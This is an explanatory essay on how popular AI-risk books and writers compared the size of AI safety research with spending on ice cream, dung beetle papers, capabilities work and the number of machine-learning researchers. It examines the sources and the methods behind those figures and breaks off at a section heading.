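# Ice Cream, Dung Beetles and AI Safety: How Popular Books Compared Safety Research with Other Spending

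## What do these comparisons set against what?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Popular books on the subject have often tried to show how small this effort is by comparing it with spending on something trivial, spending on making AI more powerful, or the total number of AI researchers.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes the risks to humanity's future as "even more neglected" than present suffering. The book also compares the tens of millions of dollars spent on making AI safe with the billions spent on making it more capable. Ord later chose a trivial good for comparison, telling a seminar at NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, that humanity spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) compared people rather than money in his essay *Nobody’s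 on the ball on AGI alignment*. He put the number of safety researchers at about 300 and the number of researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, at perhaps 100,000, or roughly 300 for each safety researcher.

The main books are James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and *The Precipice*. Later books include William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

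### Safety work, capabilities work and the overlap

People who count "AI safety research" define it in different ways. Broadly, it covers any work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. In their history of the field, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) use the narrower term "AI existential safety" for work that prevents AI from posing risks at least as morally grave as human extinction. Much of this work concerns alignment. They define an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

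Technical safety researchers do quite different kinds of work. Some reverse-engineer the neural networks inside AI models to find out how they work. Some look for mathematical proofs. Others train models on human ratings, or look for ways for people, with help from AI, to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Aschenbrenner, who surveyed these lines of work, doubted that most of them addressed the core of the problem, so even the 300 was a generous count. Some estimates also include people who campaign or who study strategy and regulation.

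Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more tasks, or to do them better. Burden and colleagues trace the rapid progress since 2012 to new neural network designs and to better computer hardware, which let researchers build much larger networks. "Capabilities spending" can therefore mean only the money for research, or it can also include the money for computers, which is a far larger sum. Much of the computer money is capital spending, which is what companies spend on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips.

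Some work counts as both safety and capabilities research. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that can continue a passage but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Developers then train it further, and much more quickly, for a particular job. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers and the developers adjust the model towards the answers that people liked. Aschenbrenner wrote that, as of 2023, all the leading AI companies used this method or a variant of it to align their current models. The same training also turns a text predictor into a product that people will pay for. If a company spends ten million dollars on it, the whole sum could reasonably be counted as either safety or capabilities spending, because there is no agreed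 rule for classifying it.

Of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff, Aschenbrenner counted about seven on the team that worked on aligning future, superhuman systems. The essay treats shaping present-day chatbots as a very different and easier problem. Someone who also counted that work as safety would get a larger number for the same company in the same month.

Funding for whole organisations raises the same difficulty. The handbook chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* examines the tension in trying to build highly capable AI as part of an effort to make it safe. A grant to a laboratory that does this could count as spending on safety or on capabilities, depending on whether it is classified by its purpose or its result.

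What the safety side of a comparison covers also depends on the meaning of existential risk. Ord defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, as would a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. A dark age from which humanity eventually recovered would not qualify, however terrible. AI is one source of existential risk, alongside others such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The ice-cream line covers all of them, so it is not strictly about AI safety. Some AI safety research also falls outside existential risk, because it concerns severe harms that would leave humanity's long-term potential intact.

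### How smallness became an argument for giving

A tiny budget for an enormous problem sounds like a criticism of everyone who failed to fund work on it. Donors in effective altruism, a movement that Ord helped to start, also saw it as a reason to give to that problem before others. Members of the movement try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can.

The reasoning grew out of the practical question of what a donor with no fixed cause should fund. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) reported that the staff of GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project within the charity evaluator GiveWell, had spent several months mainly on choosing causes, because they wanted to survey the options before studying any one in depth. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Karnofsky had developed a scheme based on importance, tractability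 and neglectedness by about 2013. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. It still lists these three among its criteria and, other things being equal, still prefers causes that get less attention from other funders.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, defines each criterion in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Importance is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that would go away if the resources for it doubled. Neglectedness is how few people or dollars already go toward the problem. In late 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a numerical version that multiplies the three factors to get marginal value, the good that the next dollar or worker would do.

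80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* explains why low spending on a problem counts in favour of working on it. It compares progress to picking fruit from a tree, where the first pickers take the low-hanging fruit and everyone after them has to climb. Its real examples include a malaria charity that sends medicine first to the places with the most malaria and the least medicine. With more money, the charity moves on to places where each dollar saves fewer lives. The guide's rule of thumb is that if two problems are similar in scale and one gets ten times the resources, progress on it will be roughly ten times harder.

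The advisers turned this into points. In 80,000 Hours' framework, a problem with direct spending of $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness and one with $100 million scores 6, and every two points stand for a factor of ten. According to the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts, the scheme ranked risks from AI first among ten focus areas in 2016 and health in developing countries last, with AI more than a thousand times as promising on the advisers' baseline assumptions. Part of that lead came from the size of the stakes, but a low estimate of safety spending also directly raised AI's score.

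80,000 Hours notes that neglect is a good sign only where other people have bad reasons for ignoring the problem, a condition that is easy to lose in a one-line comparison. If nobody funds something because it is worthless or impossible, the lack of funding is no reason to support it. The careers guide illustrates this with a joke about a neglected cause, a campaign to bring back the discontinued clear cola Crystal Pepsi. A budget figure covers only one of the scheme's three factors, so an author who relies on it has to argue for the other two separately.

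### Four checks on a comparison

These comparisons are easier to judge when readers know what each figure includes, which year it describes, who did the counting, and whether the two figures measure the same kind of quantity.

The choice of scope usually distorts these comparisons most. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. The organisation also distinguishes direct effort, by people consciously working on a problem, from indirect effort, by people who help solve it while doing something else. In ageing, for example, most progress probably comes from general medical research and little from the few institutes devoted to ageing itself. 80,000 Hours normally counts only direct effort and adjusts for indirect effort when it rates tractability, because doubling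 direct effort achieves less on a problem that already gets a lot of indirect help. This is sound within the full scheme, but an author who takes only the spending figure omits the correction.

Aschenbrenner compares 300 researchers with 100,000, but he describes the larger group in two different ways. At one point he calls them "capabilities researchers", and at another he describes them as everyone who works on machine learning or AI. The second group is wider because it includes people who apply existing methods to medical scans or crop yields, as well as the safety researchers.

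Dates matter because both sides of the comparison grow quickly. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, found that earlier writers had generally put the number of full-time researchers at around 100. McAleese counted 400, of whom 300 did technical work, and the technical group had been growing exponentially for several years. By that count, anyone who repeated the old figure in autumn 2022 was off by a factor of four. On the capabilities side, Burden and colleagues reproduce an estimate that the computing used to train leading AI systems doubled about every ten months from around 2015. At that pace it grows more than fivefold in two years. Cost rises more slowly than computing because chips improve, but comparing a safety budget from one year with a capabilities figure from two years later is still misleading.

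Many of the figures for AI safety come from people in or close to the field, because hardly anyone else has tried to count. These people know who works where, but they also tend to believe that the field deserves more money, and a narrow definition of safety work makes that case look stronger. AI companies have the opposite incentive, to describe as much of their ordinary work as possible as safety. An interested party can still produce a careful estimate, and a stated range is one sign of care. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2023) estimated about 400 people, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. Hilton put about three quarters of them in technical research and the rest in strategy, governance and advocacy. Compared with 100,000 researchers, that interval gives a ratio anywhere from 500 to one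 down to 100 to one. The 100,000 is itself a guess, which Aschenbrenner supported by noting that 30,000 people attended a single conference in 2021.

Those two numbers are also in different units. Hilton counted full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. Conference attendance includes everyone who comes, even a student who stays for one afternoon.

The mismatch can be much larger with money, because a year's research budget, a market's sales and an investment in buildings are all measured in dollars. Suppose, to use invented figures, that safety groups spend $100 million a year on salaries and computing, and people spend $50 billion a year on some snack. The ratio is 500 to one. But most of the $50 billion pays for ingredients, factory wages, lorries and shops. If the snack makers spend $500 million a year on developing new snacks, comparing research with research gives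 a ratio of five to one. The sales figure shows what people will pay for a small pleasure, which may be all that an author wants from it, but it isn't a budget that an official or company could have moved to safety.

Now suppose AI companies spend $40 billion in the same year on data centres and chips. These will last for several years, and the companies will use some of them to serve existing customers and some to develop new models.

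| What goes on the capabilities side (invented figures) | Amount | Ratio to $100 million of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| All capital spending in the year | $40 billion | 400 to 1 |
| One year's share, if the assets last five years | $8 billion | 80 to 1 |
| The half of that share that goes to developing new models | $4 billion | 40 to 1 |

Every row is true of the same imaginary industry. The last row is the closest match to a year of safety research, although it still leaves out the capabilities researchers' salaries. If the original count had missed another $100 million that the companies spent on their own safety teams, the ratio would be 20 to one instead of 40 to one.

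Comparisons over time also need care, because the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending can fall while the absolute gap between them grows. If safety spending rises from $10 million to $100 million while capabilities spending rises from $1 billion to $5 billion, the ratio falls from 100:1 to 50:1, but the gap grows from $990 million to $4.9 billion. An author could correctly report either that safety is catching up or that it is falling further behind, depending on the measure used.

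## Where did the comparison with trivial subjects begin?

The comparison is older than the popular books on AI, and at first it was about the amount of academic work rather than money. Bostrom (2002) wrote in *Existential Risks* that scholars had studied "the life-habits of the dung fly" more than existential risks. The paper's first version dates from 2001, thirteen years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

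The line appears in a list of recommendations near the end of the paper. Bostrom had just admitted that researchers always conclude that their own field needs more research, and he used the comparison with the fly to show that this time the request was justified. He gave no count and cited no source. The line reads like a joke with a serious point, and testing it would require deciding what counts as work on existential risk.

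The paper lists nuclear war as an existential risk, and in a later recommendation Bostrom mentions the "vast literature" on its strategy and politics. If that literature counts as work on existential risk, it is almost certainly larger than the literature on the dung fly. The remark is plausible only for work that is mainly about the end of humanity or of its prospects. Little such work existed in 2001, when Bostrom was still introducing the term "existential risk".

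The encyclopedia entry *Extinction, Human* repeats the remark in almost the same words, but the neglected topic there is near-term human extinction, which is narrower than existential risk.

### From the dung fly to all beetles

In 2007 the health economist Jason Matheny published an article in the journal *Risk Analysis* on reducing the risk of human extinction. According to a passage reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*, he searched two databases, EconLit and the Social Sciences Citation Index, and found "virtually nothing" on the cost-effectiveness of reducing extinction risks. This finding concerns only cost-effectiveness analysis, so it does not mean that little had been written about nuclear strategy or asteroid impacts.

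The beetle comparison comes from an article in the magazine GOOD, whose author quoted Matheny's finding and, in the same sentence, a remark by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg. Sandberg was Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. The two had noted, in a personal communication, that papers on Coleoptera (beetles) outnumbered papers on "human extinction" by orders of magnitude. The magazine's author invited readers to check this on Google Scholar, where "coleoptera" returned 245,000 results and "human extinction" fewer than 1,200. These two numbers appear to be the magazine's own, though it is easy to credit them to Matheny's article because the sentence that quotes his finding also mentions the beetles.

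The ratio of more than 200 to one owes a lot to the choice of search terms. Coleoptera is the scientific name for the order that contains every beetle, with more than 350,000 named species. Entomologists routinely put the name in their titles and abstracts, so searching for it finds research on crop pests, timber pests and much else. People who study threats to humanity have no similar habit of using "human extinction", the other search term. A paper on whether smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests after a nuclear war is plainly relevant to human survival but may not contain the phrase.

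### Bostrom's chart and the press

A decade after his comparison with the dung fly, Bostrom made the comparison again with data in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He called it striking how little academic attention existential risks had received compared with less important topics. A bar chart shows how many papers on each of four topics were listed in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, in August 2012. In the published version, the topics are dung beetles, Star Trek, zinc oxalate (a chemical compound) and human extinction. A manuscript version has snowboarding instead of Star Trek.

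Bostrom gave no figure for any of the bars, so nobody can quote an exact ratio from the chart. The vertical axis ends at 1,000 papers in the published version and 1,200 in the manuscript, so even the most popular topic had no more than about 1,200 papers, and dung beetles were also a small subject by this measure.

In a footnote, Bostrom also wrote that scholarly treatments of existential risk as such, or even of the risk of human extinction, are rare, and he gave four examples. But he added that a great deal of academic literature bears on individual existential risks or on questions relevant to many of them. The chart therefore shows a shortage of work on the general subject, but it doesn't show that scholars had ignored nuclear war, pandemics or asteroids.

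That qualification disappeared when journalists picked up the story. A news feature on the Oxford Martin School's website, *How are humans going to become extinct?*, said that academics had published more papers on snowboarding than on human extinction "last year". Bostrom consulted the database in August 2012, but it holds papers from many earlier years. The reporter had presented a cumulative total as one year's output, which the chart does not support. The snowboarding comparison came from the manuscript version.

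Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* described Bostrom as lamenting that there were far too many papers on dung beetles and snowboarding, and called this "amusingly wrong-headed". The writer thought that if a topic exists, somebody will spend a lifetime asking questions about it. Bostrom had complained only that extinction got too little attention. But calling a topic "less important" next to a picture of its paper count invites the reading that it has too many papers, and the writer ended up defending other people's research instead of discussing extinction.

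Dung beetles were also an odd choice for a trivial subject, and the comparison is funny mainly because of the word "dung". Hemmings, Evans and Andrew (2025), in *Spatial and temporal trends in dung beetle research*, note that the beetles have interested scientists for centuries, including the 19th-century entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. The paper's keywords include "ecosystem services", the benefits that people get from nature. Dung beetles provide several of these by burying manure, which returns nutrients to the soil and clears pasture.

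### The 2019 recount

The claim was still circulating several years later. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in an article for the news site Vox, quoted Sandberg as writing that there were more academic papers on dung beetles than on "the fate of H. sapiens". A contributor to the EA Forum, who was often suspicious of arguments based on the number of search results, decided to check the claim.

The contributor, who published the results as *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, used Google Scholar because Scopus required registration. Google Scholar gave similar results for 2012, the year of Bostrom's chart. For the new count, the contributor searched on 4 February 2019 for material dated 2018 or later, a period of about thirteen months. The first search for risk papers used only the phrase "human extinction", and later ones added more terms.

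| Google Scholar search, 2018 to 4 February 2019 | Results | Dung beetle results for each risk result |
|---|---|---|
| "Dung beetle" or "dung beetles" | 1,830 | – |
| "Human extinction" | 449 | 4.1 |
| "Human extinction", "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | 940 | 1.9 |
| Those three phrases, plus terms for asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and dangerous gamma-ray bursts | 1,180 | 1.6 |

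Adding two phrases that researchers in the field commonly use cut the ratio from 4.1 to 1.9. The contributor then nearly closed the rest of the gap by shortening "global catastrophic risk" to "catastrophic risk", but insurers use the shorter phrase for hurricanes and droughts. Adding "mass extinction" produced more than twice as many results as the dung beetle search, but nearly all of those papers were about natural history.

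Google Scholar lists some works only because other publications cite them, and users can exclude these from their results. When the contributor then did so, the dung beetle results fell from 1,830 to 1,080, while the longest risk search still returned roughly 1,180, which put risk research slightly ahead.

The contributor then read a sample of papers from both searches. The beetle papers were about dung beetles, but many of the risk papers had nothing to do with threats to humanity, including physics papers that matched the gamma-ray search terms. The contributor judged that beetle papers would still outnumber risk papers without these, but did not publish a corrected total.

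Sandberg was probably right about which subject had more papers. The recount gives much weaker support to any particular ratio, because a few reasonable changes to the search lowered the ratio from about four to one to slightly below one to one. Reading the papers was the most informative step, but people who quote search totals usually skip it.

### What a count of search results measures

A search engine counts documents that contain certain words, so the result depends on whether a subject has a settled name. "Dung beetle" is an old and unambiguous label, but "existential risk" was new in 2002, and Bostrom still described many of the field's key concepts as quite new a decade later. Earlier relevant work is scattered under other headings. The phrase "human extinction" is also narrower than Bostrom's subject. His 2013 paper divides existential risks into four classes: human extinction,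 permanent stagnation, a technologically mature civilisation that is badly flawed, and one that starts well but is later ruined.

The gap is wider still for AI, because none of the searches in the recount included a term for artificial intelligence. A technical paper on how to supervise an advanced AI system would have counted only if it also mentioned extinction, existential risk or one of the other phrases. Bostrom put machine superintelligence first in a list of the risks that most deserved study, yet the only risk term in the chart is "human extinction". The counts are evidence about a small field that studies humanity's survival in general. Measuring the share of AI papers that concern safety would need a separate count.

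The counts also depend on the database. Scopus searches normally cover titles, abstracts and keywords, whereas Google Scholar searches the full text of many documents and so picks up passing mentions. In the recount, Google Scholar found 1,830 dung beetle results in about thirteen months, more than Scopus listed in total for any topic in Bostrom's chart. The gap reflects differences in what the two services cover and how they match words, not a sudden surge in dung beetle research, so their counts can't safely be compared.

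A reader of the recount wondered whether dung beetles were an unusually popular animal to study, and whether antelopes or sea urchins would have made the chart look less extreme. The same reader also made a point in the other direction. Research on existential risk is more or less a whole field, so the fair comparison would be with all papers on animals, or all of biology, and risk research would look much worse. Both points are reasonable. An author who wants a striking contrast can choose from thousands of narrow subjects, and some of them will sound silly and have plenty of papers. Bostrom's swap of Star Trek for snowboarding shows how little the argument depends on which subject is used.

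Papers are also only one product of work on a problem. The contributor behind the recount thought that more people were probably paid to study biological topics involving dung beetles than to study human extinction. The reverse is probably true outside universities, because governments and others spend far more time and money on preventing catastrophes than on beetles. A government programme that tracks asteroids may produce few papers, and a national vaccine stockpile produces none. A shortage of papers on human extinction is therefore weak evidence about how much the world spends on preventing it.

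A low count also needs an explanation. Piper argued that reducing these risks takes careful development of new technology, measures to keep unsafe systems out of use, and international agreements, all of which are hard to achieve. Bostrom added that the biggest risks don't suit ready-made research methods, and that markets supply too little work on making humanity safer because nobody can capture more than a small part of the benefit. The recount's author gave more practical reasons: few classes taught the subject, few people had written down its open questions, and few reliable methods existed for making progress. These explanations matter to a donor. If markets undervalue the work, good projects may lack money, but if nobody yet knows how to do the research, more money could produce papers without making anyone safer.

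Bostrom worried about something close to the second outcome. He expected that if more funding arrived, too much of it might go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods. The number of papers would then rise while the most dangerous problems stayed neglected. The literature has expanded since the chart was made. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) report in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* that research on global catastrophic and existential risk has grown considerably over the past two decades. Anyone who repeats the dung beetle line in 2026 is describing the literature as it stood in 2012, or in early 2019 at the latest.

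### The lipstick line

People often credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with another version of the comparison, which contrasts spending on lipstick marketing with spending on the dangers of AI. No essay, talk, interview or other first-hand source for the line has turned up, so nobody can say when he made the remark, if he did, or which spending it was meant to cover. The line may well be genuine, and the cosmetics industry's advertising budget makes the contrast easy to believe, but it is best treated as an unsourced saying until somebody finds the original. Toby Ord's comparison with ice cream has the same form, but it has a traceable author and makes a definite claim.

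## What did the AI-risk books actually say?

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar reportedly compare the few hundred people who work on AI safety with the tens of thousands who build AI. Apart from the one in *The Precipice*, this is the best-supported example of such a comparison in the popular books. Stuart Russell and William MacAskill made looser remarks about how much effort AI safety gets or needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a ban on research that makes AI more capable, which a larger safety budget would not achieve.

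The evidence is weaker for five earlier books: James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014), Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). No figure of this kind is confirmed for any of them, so citing any of these books as an example of the comparison would require a page reference. There is also no good evidence that they lack such a figure, so we can't use them to determine how common the comparison was.

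### Russell's "couple of bright people"

Authors in the 2010s were describing a very small field, so almost any profession would have looked enormous by comparison. McAleese collected several later estimates, including about 30 safety researchers in 2017, the year of *Life 3.0*, and about 50 people working full-time on technical safety in 2020.

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote a leading AI textbook, used a joke about the size of the effort in *Human Compatible* (2019). One chapter answers AI researchers who thought that superhuman AI was not yet worth worrying about. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, the chapter ends with a quotation about the two camps, which comes from a blog post Alexander wrote in 2015. The sceptics say that "a couple of bright people" should probably start on the problem, but that nobody should panic or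 try to ban AI research. The believers say the same two things in the opposite order.

The ice-cream comparison treats the small amount spent on safety research as a problem, whereas the quotation presents the research as a request so modest that even sceptics accept it. Neither camp in the quotation complains about a budget. Taken literally, the request was out of date by 2019, because dozens of people were already doing the work. The quotation shows that the two sides differed more in tone than in what they wanted done, but it doesn't measure how neglected the problem was.

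Russell also compared AI with a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He argued that if astronomers found one, the world would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. He was replying to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had likened worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

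The asteroid in Russell's example is a better comparison than a trivial good like ice cream in one respect, because it raises the question of how much preparation a threat requires, and spending on ice cream has no bearing on that. But the asteroid has a known path and date, and AI has neither. A reader who thinks the danger from AI is unlikely or very distant will not accept that the two cases call for the same response.

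In *Human Compatible*, too, the scope of "safety" shifts within the book. Alexander thought Russell made the subject sound normal by starting with problems readers already knew, such as biased algorithms and faked videos, and then arguing that future systems would have similar faults on a larger scale. This may be a good way to teach the subject, but it makes safety researchers harder to count. Alexander complained that algorithmic bias was already getting enormous press coverage. If work on bias counts as AI safety, the field was much larger than the estimates of 30 or 50 people.

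### MacAskill's 0.1%

MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and another founder of effective altruism, gave a share of resources instead of a headcount. In an 80,000 Hours interview about longtermism, the view that the long-term future should be a moral priority, he said that "maybe" 0.1% of society's resources went to the cause. He thought the share should be higher.

MacAskill's figure appears to cover humanity's long-term future in general, and it is far too large to be a figure for AI safety. The world economy produced roughly $100 trillion in 2022, so 0.1% of it would be about $100 billion. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. MacAskill's figure is at least 2,000 times larger.

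MacAskill was speaking off the cuff and qualified his figure with "maybe". He is more careful with a different spending figure in his book, *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In the endnotes, he reports that the United States spent 3.1% of its economic output on research and development in 2019. He then adjusts the figure upwards, partly because companies in one survey said that official research budgets captured only 55% of what they spent on innovation.

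Safety spending has the same problem, because much of the work that makes a company's AI systems behave well may never appear in a budget labelled "safety". Readers can trace MacAskill's figures through the notes on the book's website, since the hardcover and e-book contain only a selection.

### Suleyman's few hundred against tens of thousands

Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind, later ran the start-up Inflection AI and then became chief executive of Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave*, written with Bhaskar, is about AI and synthetic biology. Its last chapter proposes ten steps towards "containment", which Suleyman and Bhaskar define as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially close down technologies. The first step is technical safety, and the comparison of staff numbers appears in that section.

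The wording comes from survival8's *Ten Steps Towards Containment (Ch14)* (2026), a blog summary of the chapter. It says "tens of thousands" of people build frontier AI (the most advanced systems) and "only a few hundred" work on safety. Its opening includes the phrase "your 500–700 word blog-style synthesis", so a chatbot almost certainly wrote it. The summary is reasonable evidence that Suleyman made this kind of comparison, but a poor source for his exact words or numbers.

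The word "frontier" is the most likely mistake. OpenAI had roughly 400 staff in 2023 by Leopold Aschenbrenner's count, and a dozen companies of that size would employ fewer than 5,000 people. To reach tens of thousands, Suleyman would have had to include AI researchers who worked on much less advanced systems. A group of 20,000 to 90,000 would outnumber 300 safety researchers by between 67 and 300 to one.

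A plausible source for the figure of a few hundred is *State of AI Report 2022*, a yearly industry review by Benaich and Hogarth (2022). They estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI laboratories, up from fewer than 100 in the previous year's report. The review came out in October 2022, eleven months before *The Coming Wave*. But no citation connects the two, and other estimates from 2022 would fit just as well.

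If Suleyman did use that report, he was comparing safety staff at large laboratories with AI researchers at all kinds of institutions, which leaves out safety researchers at universities and non-profits. Part of the apparent tripling in a year may come from a more thorough search, since the earlier figure was only the number the previous report had identified.

Suleyman's example of successful safety work also raises a question about whom the comparison counts. According to survival8, he argues that safety work pays off because AI systems used to produce blatantly biased and racist text, and developers greatly reduced the problem by training them on human feedback. *Book review*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, guesses that about a third of the human effort in training GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, went into tasks such as stopping it from producing pornography or racist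 jokes. The guess has no data behind it, but if it is even roughly right, a count that included the people who did this work would come to more than a few hundred. Since Suleyman uses this work as his example of safety, his count should include them.

Suleyman doubted that safety research could be separated from building AI. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that people inside the laboratories who cared about safety generally believed they had to build the systems to make progress on it. He thought outsiders would always be a couple of years behind.

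Suleyman's company, Inflection, shows how hard it would be to apply the comparison. It had about 40 staff and was building one of the world's largest supercomputers. Suleyman called safety and "behaviour alignment" its top priority, and said that its chatbot resisted every known trick for making it misbehave. He also said that Inflection was too small to release safety tools for others, as OpenAI had done. A count of Inflection's safety researchers might range from zero, if based on job titles, to 40, if based on the company's stated priorities.

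Suleyman gave another example of how little outside scrutiny there was. For years Toby Ord visited DeepMind nearly every week, which Suleyman called "pretty cool". But Suleyman was unsure how much difference the visits made, and did not consider them a practical form of oversight. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that the world needed more than one person doing this.

| Book | Effort on the problem | What the author compared it with | Basis |
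|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat, Armstrong, Bostrom, Tegmark and Chivers (2013–2019) | No confirmed figure | No confirmed comparison | Unsettled |
| Russell (2019) | "A couple of bright people" | What sceptics would accept | Quotation in a review |
| MacAskill (2022) | "Maybe" 0.1% of society's resources, apparently for the long-term future | All of society's resources | Interview with the author |
| Suleyman and Bhaskar (2023) | A few hundred safety researchers | Tens of thousands of people building AI | Machine-written summary |
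| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | No confirmed figure | No confirmed comparison | Unsettled |

### What the authors asked for

The earlier authors mostly wanted attention, researchers and money. Barrat, a documentary film-maker, wrote to warn the public. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Armstrong's book, which ends with an appeal for research, funds and awareness. MIRI depended on donations for this kind of research, so the book was also a fundraising appeal. Chivers, a science journalist, wrote mainly about the people who worried about AI.

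Bostrom ended *Superintelligence* by asking people to start work on the control problem, the problem of keeping a system much more intelligent than its makers from acting against their interests. Slate Star Codex treats Russell's book as a progress report on that request. Russell's group at Berkeley had spent part of the five years between the two books on an approach called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A machine built this way tries to do what a person really wants, which it can only estimate. It treats the person's commands as evidence of those wishes. If the person reaches for the off switch, that is also evidence, which gives the machine a reason to let itself be switched off.

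Russell therefore wanted AI researchers to change the standard way they design systems, which is a larger request than a couple of bright people. His approach also had a problem. The machine has to start with a range of guesses about what people want. If the range is too narrow, it may exclude the truth, and if it includes every possibility, the machine can never learn anything useful. Russell admitted that nobody had a working system that solved this. More researchers might have helped, but comparing headcounts couldn't show how many were needed or how soon they would succeed.

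Tegmark, a physicist, helped found the Future of Life Institute, which received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 for research on making AI beneficial. In *Life 3.0* he reproduces a set of principles from the institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. One is that investment in AI should come with funding for research on ensuring its beneficial use. The principle sets no ratio between the two, so a company could comply by spending one dollar in a hundred or one in a million on such research.

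MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that it didn't yet matter whether the right share for the long-term future was 1%, 10% or more, because he would be very happy if society reached 1%, ten times his guess at the current share. He was confident that the long-term future should be one of society's priorities, which is enough to support a 1% target, but he was much less willing to defend in public the view that it is the most important one.

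Suleyman's request was the largest. He wanted governments and others to "encourage, incentivize, and directly fund much more work" on safety, and called for "an Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety". The original Apollo Moon programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, including contractors, roughly a thousand times the few hundred safety researchers in Suleyman's comparison. He also proposed a law that would make companies spend at least a set share of their research budgets on safety. Unlike the Asilomar principle, this would tie safety spending to capabilities spending.

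The Apollo comparison implies that effort is the main thing missing. In *AI's Wave*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs object that Suleyman overlooks the economist Richard R. Nelson's distinction between "the moon and the ghetto". Landing on the Moon was difficult engineering, but everyone could agree on what success meant. Lifting people out of poverty is harder to organise because people disagree about the causes and about what would count as a solution. Mitcham and Fuchs argue that an international AI safety programme would face the same kind of difficulty, even if the money were available.

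The LessWrong reviewer was more sympathetic. *Book review* accepts that an Apollo programme might suit parts of the field where researchers roughly agree on what they want, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. But there was little agreement on how to give an AI the right goals, and nobody knew who was asking the right questions. The reviewer thought the leading method, training on human feedback, would be adequate only if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. One large central project might commit the field to that method and discourage stranger ideas that could prove safer.

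This objection applies only to a programme with a single plan. A government could spend the same money on many independent groups, some of which could work on ideas that most of the field rejected. Suleyman's comparison supports spending more, but it doesn't show whether to organise the work like the Moon landing or like ordinary university science.

He also wanted more time for the work. His other steps include independent audits of AI systems and restrictions on the supply of advanced chips, which he thought could slow development for a while. Wiblin asked how this fitted with Inflection's plans, since the company expected to train models far larger than GPT-4 within 18 months. Suleyman replied that training at that scale was not dangerous in itself, and that other companies would be no less likely to build such models if he stayed out. That reply is hard to reconcile with a complaint that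 too many people work on building AI, because each of the tens of thousands who do could say the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares went furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that they suggest banning all AI capabilities research immediately and restarting it only in the distant future, when the prospects look better. MIRI, where both of them work, expects any plausible progress in regulation, company behaviour or safety research to be orders of magnitude too weak. Alexander illustrates their view by comparing such measures to wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. On this view, raising the number of safety researchers from hundreds to thousands would not solve the problem. A ban could close the gap between capabilities and safety spending without extra money for safety.

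By then the field was also attracting money and talent. While making grants for AI safety, Alexander had asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with Harvard graduates or famous scientists on their side. MIRI's answer was "moral clarity". Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25% and prefers gradual measures, such as keeping AI companies honest and learning how AI systems form goals. He still agrees with the older books that humanity spends too little on preventing its own destruction.

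## Does humanity really spend more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction?

Humanity spends far more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction, by the definition Toby Ord uses in *The Precipice*. People bought about $60 billion of ice cream in 2018, and Ord put spending aimed at existential risk at well under $1 billion a year. Ice cream spending is still higher after adding spending on biosecurity and on reducing the risk of nuclear war. It is lower if more than about 13% of the world's climate spending counts as protection against existential risk.

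### The sentence and its endnote

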